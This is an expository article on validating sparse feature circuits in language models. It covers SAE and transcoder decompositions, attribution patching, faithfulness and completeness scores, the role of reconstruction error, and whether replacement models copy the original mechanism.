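# Validating sparse feature circuits built from SAE and transcoder features

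## How a circuit of sparse features is built and scored

A sparse feature circuit is a small graph that describes how a language model produces one behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular subject. The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning a person can state, such as "plural noun". The edges show which features influence which others. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) presented an automatic method for finding these graphs and two scores for checking them. Each graph is a hypothesis that can misdescribe the model even when every node has a sensible label, so it matters what the scores measure.

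### Neurons, features and circuits

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, the model computes a series of vectors, whose numbers are called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between positions, so that a verb can agree with a subject several words back. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original size. Both parts add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum that every later layer reads from. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

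*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a computational graph whose nodes are terms in the computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Proposing one means claiming that the rest of the model could lose its information about the particular input without much change in the result on the task.

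Neurons, the individual coordinates of a model's activations, could serve as a circuit's nodes, but they are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions holds at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a single coordinate then picks up several features at once. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap, if the feature directions are perpendicular to one another but do not line up with the coordinate axes.

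In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that neurons are a poor unit. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons, namely coordinates of the MLP's output, where nothing in the architecture ties a feature to an axis. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons.

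### The decomposition and its error term

Marks and colleagues build their circuits from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that rewrites one activation vector as a sum of a few features. For an activation vector x the decomposition is

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + e(x)

Each feature vᵢ is a direction of length 1. Its activation on this input, fᵢ(x), is never negative and is zero for most features. The vector b is constant, and e(x) is the reconstruction error, the difference between the true vector and the SAE's output.

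Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total feature activation, which drives most activations to zero. Reducing the penalty tends to increase the error, so in practice some error remains. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,384 features each. Shi and colleagues point out that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that an SAE only estimates them.

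Marks and colleagues replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. This sum equals x exactly, so adding the SAE does not change the model's output, whereas using the reconstruction alone would produce a somewhat different network. The feature activations and the error become separate variables in the computation, so researchers can read them, overwrite them and take gradients with respect to them. Every feature activation at every token position becomes a node in the graph, as does every error vector.

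An error node carries the part of the model's activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct at that point. It is a whole vector with no label, so it explains nothing by itself. Including it lets the graph reproduce the original model's output, and its weight in a circuit shows how much of the behaviour runs through uninterpreted parts of the model.

Marks and colleagues hold the error constant when they measure a feature's influence. If they instead recomputed it as x minus the reconstruction each time a feature changed, raising fᵢ by 0.1 would shift the error by −0.1 vᵢ and leave x unchanged, so every feature would appear to have no effect.

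### From a pair of sentences to a graph

The construction starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input. The metric m is the difference in log-probability between the two candidate verbs:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" a probability of 0.03 after "The teacher", m is ln(0.03/0.60), about −3.0. After "The teachers", m should be positive.

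To measure how much a node a matters, one runs the model on the patch input and records the value of a. One then runs the clean input again, overwrites a with the recorded value, and lets everything downstream follow from it. The change in the metric is the node's indirect effect:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean input)

This procedure, activation patching, needs a separate run for every node. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with three SAEs each, or about 1.3 million features at each token position. Only around 100 features per SAE are active on a typical token, but patching just those still takes thousands of runs per position for every pair of sentences.

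Attribution patching replaces those runs with a straight-line estimate. It takes the gradient of m with respect to a, which is the rate at which the metric changes as a changes, and multiplies it by the distance a would travel:

estimated IE(a) = (gradient of m at the clean value of a) × (patch value − clean value)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. Suppose a feature has activation 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1. Switching the feature to its patch value should lower m by 1, so on the clean input the feature was pushing the model towards "are", the wrong verb. A singular-noun feature that supports "is" would have a negative gradient. With the same activations and a gradient of −0.5, its estimated effect would be +1.

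The estimate is accurate only to the extent that m responds linearly to the feature's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) restates the best-known failure, which is that a node gets a small score when the gradient is close to zero at its clean value, however much the node matters. For example, if m rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 0.9 and is flat beyond that, the gradient at a clean value of 2 is 0. The estimated effect is then also 0, although moving the feature from 2 to 0 lowers m by 0.9. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes the opposite error, in which a connection's response curve bends so that the linear estimate overshoots.

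Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several points. Marks and colleagues use 10 equally spaced points between the patch value and the clean value, then multiply the average by the same distance as before. In the invented case, the points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. Five are on the sloped part, where the gradient is 1, and five are on the flat part, where it is 0, so the average is 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1.0, close to the true −0.9.

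This takes more computation, because nodes that lie downstream of one another need separate passes. Marks and colleagues accept the extra computation because plain attribution patching underestimates effects in the earliest parts of the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with less computation. It replaces the local gradient with coefficients from another attribution method and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

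The method then averages each node's estimated effect over all pairs in the dataset and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a node threshold in absolute value. A circuit can therefore include features that work against the correct answer. The sentences follow a template, so the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

Edges go through a similar filter. The weight of an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d is u's effect on the metric m through its direct influence on d, leaving out any influence that passes through nodes in between. It is estimated by multiplying the gradient of m with respect to d, the gradient of d with respect to u, and the change in u. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and −2, the estimated weight is −0.4.

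Marks and colleagues use a node threshold of 0.2 and an edge threshold of 0.02 to draw the circuit for the simplest agreement sentences in Pythia-70M. They chose thresholds like these by hand to keep the number of nodes that a person must label manageable. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, so a circuit's score means little without its size.

For tasks with no natural pairs of inputs, the method uses single inputs and sets the patch value to 0, as Marks and colleagues do when they edit a classifier with their SHIFT technique.

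### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers use the estimates only to choose which nodes enter the circuit. They score the circuit by switching nodes off and running the model on sentence pairs that they did not use to find it. A poor estimate can therefore produce a poor circuit, but it cannot inflate that circuit's score.

Here, switching off a node means replacing its value with its average over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. Wang and colleagues prefer this to setting nodes to zero, since zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a node's usual level. If a plural feature has activation 2 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 1 on all of them. The feature still carries whatever the sentences have in common, but no longer indicates whether a particular sentence's subject is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues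 compute the average separately for each token position.

Let m(M) be the average metric for the full model M, m(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, and m(∅) the average when every node is. For scoring, the metric compares the correct verb with the incorrect one, so that higher is better. The faithfulness score is the share of the model's performance, above the fully ablated baseline, that the circuit retains:

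faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The completeness score is the same ratio for the circuit's complement, which is everything except the circuit:

completeness = (m(complement) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a high completeness score means that the circuit is incomplete.

In an invented example, m(M) = 4.0, m(∅) = 0.5, m(C) = 3.3 and m(complement) = 0.9. Faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, so the circuit alone keeps four fifths of the performance. Completeness is 0.4 / 3.5 ≈ 0.11, so the rest of the model keeps about a tenth without the circuit. Both ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if nodes outside the circuit push the output away from the right answer, ablating them can raise faithfulness above 1.

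Marks and colleagues leave the first third of each circuit out of the scores because early nodes tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to build the circuit. Arora and colleagues later adopted both ratios, as did *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

The faithfulness score does not measure two other properties that researchers also call "faithfulness". One is whether a replacement component, such as a transcoder (a network that reproduces the output of an MLP layer from its input), gives accurate output. The other, stricter property is whether the replacement computes its output by the same steps as the original.

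Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary because a circuit can be enough for a behaviour without including everything the model uses for it. In the standard example, from Wang and colleagues, a model has two identical routes, each sufficient for the task. A circuit containing only one of them has perfect faithfulness. Measuring completeness reveals the omission, because the complement still contains the other route and performs the task equally well. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where certain attention heads take over a copying task only after the heads that normally do it are disabled.

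Searching node by node makes such omissions likely. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children who each throw a rock at the same bottle. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so testing one cause at a time suggests that neither mattered. Mueller adds that nobody has yet demonstrated such exact redundancy in large language models, where parallel causes more often have additive effects that can each be measured.

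Completeness scores can also fail to detect a missing node. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that when a behaviour needs two nodes together, removing either one destroys it. A circuit with only one of the two therefore gets an ideal completeness score, and the omission shows up only in its faithfulness score. The table gives the scores for idealised versions of such cases.

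| How the model does the task | What the circuit contains | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two routes suffices | One route | 1 | 1 |
| Two nodes are both necessary | One node | 0 | 0 |
| Either case above | Both routes, or both nodes | 1 | 0 |
| Two routes share an early node, and either suffices after it | The early node and one route | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, both scores are ideal even though the circuit is missing a route. Ablating the circuit also removes the early node, which the missing route needs for its input, so the complement fails and completeness is 0. Wang and colleagues use a stricter criterion that would catch this. They require the circuit and the full model to stay similar after any subset of the circuit's nodes is removed. Removing only the later part of the known route would disable the circuit, but the full model would still work through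 the other route. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so they could only sample them. The completeness score of Marks and colleagues corresponds to only one of these tests, the removal of the whole circuit.

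## Faithfulness, completeness and what the features leave out

### Scores on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of incomplete sentence in which the next word is a verb that must agree with a noun. In the simplest kind, such as "The parents", the verb directly follows its noun. In "The athlete that the managers", the verb is inside a relative clause and must agree with "managers". In "The athlete that the managers like", the verb comes after the relative clause and must agree with "athlete", although the plural "managers" is closer. In "The secretaries near the cars", a prepositional phrase separates the noun from its verb.

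Marks and colleagues score circuits on held-out sentences starting from layer 2 of Pythia-70M's six layers, counting from 0, which skips the first third of each circuit. The scores therefore give no evidence about the embeddings and the first two layers, where the model begins to represent whether a noun is plural.

Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with about 100 nodes kept most of Pythia-70M's performance, and circuits with about 500 nodes kept most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes for Pythia-70M and about 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B to keep half the performance. The neurons in this comparison are coordinates of the layers' outputs and of the residual stream, not neurons inside the MLP.

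Part of the features' advantage comes from how the method counts nodes. An error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, yet it counts as one node, the same as a single neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less harm, probably because an error in the residual stream affects everything later layers read, while an MLP or attention error affects only what one layer adds.

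The completeness test shows that the features matter too. Ablating only a few of them destroyed the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. Doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. So the error nodes cannot do the task alone, though the features also do it badly when the residual-stream error nodes are removed.

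The circuits that people have read and labelled score much lower than the headline figures. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues interpret a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one of 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. They tuned the threshold to get a small circuit with a score just above 0.2, so 0.21 is not the best the method can do. Still, their account of the mechanism rests on circuits that keep about a fifth of the model's performance. In that account, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect where the relative clause ends and carry the number information to that point.

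### The comparison with neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, and found that the choice of neurons accounts for much of the gap. Circuits of neurons taken inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits of neurons taken at its output. When the researchers selected nodes with integrated gradients, the circuits inside the MLP were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, an attribution method that takes less compute, about 200 neurons inside the MLP gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap closed.

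In this comparison, the neuron circuits did as well as the SAE circuits, even though only the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Neurons are part of the original model, so a circuit built from them has no reconstruction error.

The figure of 200 is not directly comparable with the 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M because the model and the SAEs are different. Arora and colleagues also compare one type of node at a time, whereas the earlier circuits mix nodes from attention, the MLPs and the residual stream. Still, the result removes the main reason to believe that features generally give smaller circuits than neurons. The remaining argument for features is that they are easier to understand. Crowdworkers who rated nodes from Pythia-70M for Marks and colleagues found features significantly more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons they rated were again not those inside the MLP.

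### How averaging changes the score

Marks and colleagues average the metric over all inputs before dividing, so their faithfulness score for each kind of sentence is a ratio of averages. Arora and colleagues do the same. Computing a score for every prompt and averaging those scores can badly distort the result, because each score's denominator is the full model's metric minus the ablated baseline. A model favors the right verb strongly on some prompts and barely favors it on others, where this difference can be close to zero.

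In an invented example, two prompts both have a baseline of 0.5. On the first, the full model scores 5.5 and the circuit 2.5, so faithfulness is 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.4. On the second, the full model scores 0.6 and the circuit 1.5, so faithfulness is 1.0 / 0.1 = 10. The average of the two ratios is 5.2, while the ratio of the average gains over baseline is 1.5 / 2.55, or about 0.59.

Researchers who repeated the relative-clause test on Gemma-2-2B ran into this problem. They averaged per-prompt scores for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes and got a mean faithfulness of 0.833 over 50,538 prompts. The mean fell to 0.526 when they kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the full model clearly preferred the right verb, meaning its metric was above 4.

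That drop does not carry over to the published scores, because a single prompt on which the model is unsure does not make a ratio of averages extreme. The replication also chose its nodes by plain attribution patching instead of integrated gradients. But it found that on the remaining prompts the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the other half, which any average would hide. A faithfulness of 0.5 can mean that a circuit recovers half of the model's performance on every prompt, or all of it on half of the prompts. The second case would suggest that the model uses some other mechanism for the rest.

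### The argument from reconstruction error

Removing error nodes damages feature circuits, and this is the basis of an objection to feature circuits in general. Reconstruction errors have causal effects, but nobody has interpreted them. According to the objection, the features therefore don't explain a circuit that needs its error nodes.

There is good evidence that SAE errors have causal effects. In the SAEs for Pythia-70M, the errors make up only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, according to Marks and colleagues, yet the circuits depend heavily on the errors in the residual stream. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier test by Gurnee of whether such errors do more harm than random disturbances of the same size. Gurnee replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random vector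 at the same distance from the original, then used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. For the residual stream, the reconstruction moved them 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random vector did. For attention SAEs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee called SAE errors pathological after comparing them with random vectors. This was a weak baseline because the vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, and real activations do not vary that way. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the test with perturbations that resemble the differences between real activations. The gap generally narrowed and nearly vanished at layer 6, though results varied considerably between layers. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size. This weakens the claim that SAEs fail in a peculiar way,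 but the errors still have the same causal effect on the model.

It is harder to tell whether the errors are inherently uninterpretable or just contain features the SAE has not learned. Engels and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a linear map from the original activation to the error vector. If an SAE has failed to learn some direction, the error will contain the activation's component along that direction, and a linear map can recover it. The map explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's size better, explaining 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

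The SAE error is not predictable only because the reconstructed vectors are too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, which would make the error predictable. But if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part, which the map could not predict, left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, and how the two parts change as SAEs grow is more informative. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If that trend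 continues, larger SAEs will shrink the error nodes without eliminating them.

The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also found that the outputs of SAEs on the preceding components could predict up to about 10% of the total error. So some of the content of an error node may be expressible in existing features, but most of it is not.

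### What the error nodes might contain

The replication of the relative-clause test on Gemma-2-2B also included a test of what the error nodes do. It used only prompts on which the model was confident. Mean-ablating the residual-stream error nodes at the last token, in every layer except the final two, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their values from a run without ablation, while keeping the errors ablated, raised faithfulness to between about 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant of the experiment.

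This suggests that much of what the earlier error nodes contribute passes through a modest number of features later on. There are at least three ways to explain it:

- The SAEs missed some features. The errors contain ordinary features, such as one for a plural subject, that the dictionaries never learned.
- The computation is spread over several layers. The model builds up a feature bit by bit, and an SAE trained on one layer does not recognise the partial results.
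- The ablated activations are unlike anything the model normally produces. Later layers then malfunction, whether or not the errors held any useful information.

The restoration experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Setting the late features back to their normal values gives the model information about the subject's number, so it would repair the damage whatever the cause.

Other results suggest that malfunction is not the whole explanation. Copying an error node's value from the singular sentence into the plural one, or the reverse, shifts the model towards the verb form that fits the source sentence. The paired sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so the errors must carry some information about it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested more directly whether the model responds abnormally to reconstructions. It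 moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded when the output changed most sharply. This happened at about step 41 for both real activations and their SAE reconstructions, and at about step 52 for random targets. A single reconstruction therefore behaves much like a real activation, but this is weaker evidence for circuits, where the ablation alters many layers at once.

Missing features are harder to distinguish from spread-out computation. If the features were simply missing, about a dozen SAEs in a row must have missed the same ones, which seems odd for something as common as verb agreement. Spread-out computation would explain the repeated failures. A dictionary trained on several layers together would help test this explanation, but the researchers did not manage to train a good one.

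Both premises of the objection hold for these circuits, since the errors matter and nobody can yet interpret them. The features therefore do not fully explain the behaviour, but we can't conclude that they explain nothing, because the model also fails when a few of them are removed. Marks and colleagues present the error nodes as a way to separate what the SAEs have captured from what they have not, and they accept that the uncaptured part remains uninterpretable. This is a reasonable reply, because a method that dropped the errors would have the same gap and no way to measure it. They also observed that error nodes tended to account for a smaller share of the effect in circuits built from better SAEs.

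A faithfulness score computed with error nodes measures the features and the unlabelled error vectors together. Measuring the features alone requires a score computed without error nodes, and in the residual stream that score is much worse.

### The edges

Faithfulness and completeness, as Marks and colleagues use them, test sets of nodes. Ablation switches off the nodes outside the circuit but leaves every connection among the remaining nodes working, including connections that the graph omits. Two graphs with the same nodes but different edges would therefore get identical scores. The edges turn a list of features into a proposed mechanism, and the evidence for them is a linear estimate of how one feature affects the next.

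*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how well such estimates predict the effect of zeroing one feature on the features in the next layer. Most of the SAEs in the study were TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features. In 74 to 89% of cases, across five pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept.

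Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 gives three features scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so it keeps the first two. Zeroing an upstream feature lowers the second score to 2.8, which is below the third. The second feature's activation therefore drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the intervention, so it predicts that the second feature's activation falls to 2.8 and nothing else changes.

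For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the standard prediction had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li reduced the error to 0.121 by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and selecting the top k again. For SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, the type Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, the standard prediction's error was only 0.075. Gemma Scope uses a third type, in which each feature has its own threshold, and Li did not measure those.

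On subject-verb agreement, the corrected predictions of feature values were more accurate than the standard ones, but they gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour. Li wrote each set of predicted values back into the model and compared the resulting change in verb preference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected values, 0.146 for the standard values and 0.237 for predicting no change.

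The reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's output can change much more than the model's own activation does. In the real model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li held it at its old value when writing the features back. An accurate account of which features switch on and off therefore cannot predict the output unless it also includes how the error changes with them.

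## Transcoders and whether they copy the original mechanism

The edges of an SAE circuit are hard to check because many of them pass through an MLP, which the SAEs do not describe. A feature before the MLP usually affects many neurons inside it, and a feature after the MLP combines the outputs of many neurons. The simplest kind of neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it passes on small changes only when it is active, meaning its input is positive. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore depends on which neurons are active, which varies between inputs to the model.

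*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching it on one prompt might show that it helps to activate some feature after the MLP. This does not show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure but loses what happened on each one.

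### Replacing the MLP

A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and computes

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each entry of z(x) is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly x activates it. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction it adds to the output. Training minimises

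loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the same sparsity penalty that SAEs use. An SAE's loss differs only in comparing the SAE's output with its own input.

Features in different layers now interact in a simple way. An earlier feature i adds its decoder vector dᵢ to the residual stream, and a later feature j reads the stream with its encoder vector eⱼ. At the same token position, the direct contribution of i to j is

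zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

If the earlier feature has activation 5 and the dot product is 0.6, it contributes 3 to the later feature's input. On a prompt where the earlier feature's activation is 0, it contributes nothing, but the dot product is still 0.6 because it depends only on the transcoders' weights. Whether the later feature becomes active also depends on its bias and its other inputs. If those add up to −4, the total is −1 and the later feature stays inactive.

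The fixed weight describes what the earlier feature would do if it were active, but some of these weights never have an effect in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of such weights against about 150 million tokens of text and found that a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights linked features that were never active together.

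Contributions travel between token positions through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, taking as given how much each position draws on each earlier one. Their method can then show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to those positions, which can be the interesting part. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". A graph made by Ameisen and colleagues traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

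### Evidence from small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They varied λ to get different numbers of active features and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose when they inserted each transcoder or SAE. For a given number of active features, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs in all three models. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well or better.

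They also rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The difference is too small to favor transcoders, but transcoder features are at least not much harder to understand.

A harder test was to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. In one of these blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random transcoder feature in GPT-2 small and traced what contributed to it at a token where it was very active. The contributing features pointed to a semicolon at that token, a year one token earlier, a surname two tokens earlier and an opening parenthesis six tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most included such cases, for example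 "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The guess could easily have been wrong, so this is good evidence that the connections explain when a transcoder feature is active, but it does not show that the MLP itself computes anything like that feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues also re-examined a circuit that others had studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favors endings above 37, and MLP10, the MLP in layer 10, plays a large part in this. They ranked the transcoder's features, and separately the neurons in MLP10, by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, then set all but the top few to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. The transcoder never matched the full model, though, and its performance dropped sharply once they included the 24th feature, probably because that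 feature raised the probability of all years about equally. Leaving it out fixed the drop, but they only knew to do so after seeing the scores.

Transcoders are reported to be about as faithful as SAEs, meaning that swapping in either one raises the model's loss by a similar amount. This measures the accuracy of the output. Transcoders therefore simplify connections without an obvious loss of accuracy, but those connections are part of the transcoder, and they describe the original model only if the MLP computes its output in the same way.

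### Attribution graphs and their scores

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If several consecutive layers strengthen the same signal, one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain.

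Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as error nodes and fix the attention patterns and the residual stream's normalisation factors at their original values. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. As with error nodes in SAE circuits, this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. The attribution graph then shows how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error nodes contribute to the output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones,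 so the graph doesn't show what produces the errors.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

- The graph replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone.
- The graph completeness score takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

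In a hypothetical graph, the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, weighted by 1 and 0.8, or about 0.67.

Graph completeness differs from the completeness score of Marks and colleagues. It is calculated from the graph's edges and is ideally 1, whereas their score is measured by ablating the circuit in the model and is ideally 0. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring these graphs, uses another version of graph completeness. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), this version counts only the features that a user has put into groups.

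Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built from per-layer transcoders, the kind Dunefsky and colleagues used, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

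Path length probably explains part of the gap in replacement scores. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Shorter paths raise the replacement score even if the original model performs the steps that the graph leaves out.

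### Interventions in the original model

The graph scores cannot detect a wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graph against the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn in that model and recorded how later features responded. The rank correlation between these responses and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72.

Confirming a direct edge by experiment is weaker support than it seems. With attention patterns fixed, the experiment will almost always confirm the edge, because it adds the same decoder vector and reads it with the same encoder vector used to calculate the edge. A better test is whether the effects continue correctly through further features. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the original model and in the version built from transcoders and error nodes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models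 had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged much more over further layers.

The results of their case studies mostly matched the graphs' predictions, but not in every detail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results support the existence of separate routes more strongly than any exact account of what happens along them.

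### Matching outputs without matching steps

A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original by different steps, just as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the steps to match as well as the outputs. A replacement that works differently may fail on unfamiliar inputs, and it will mislead anyone who wants to know how the original model reached its answer.

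*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes how a transcoder can fail to copy the mechanism of a one-layer network. The network returns the absolute value of each entry of a vector, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same two functions for each entry. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 in the rest, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that is active on this input and produces all three 1s at once. The original network has no such feature because it handles each entry separately.

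The sparsity penalty causes this, because following the original steps takes three active features on the repeated input, while the additional feature can produce the output alone. A transcoder can therefore reach a low reconstruction error partly by memorising common examples.

The difference is visible in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In the original network, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, on the repeated input, it also depends on the second and third inputs. When Olah penalized differences between the two Jacobians, the additional feature disappeared. Olah calls these results very preliminary and does not expect an exact match to be the right goal in real models. If features share neurons, the Jacobian will contain many small derivatives that are only side effects of the sharing.

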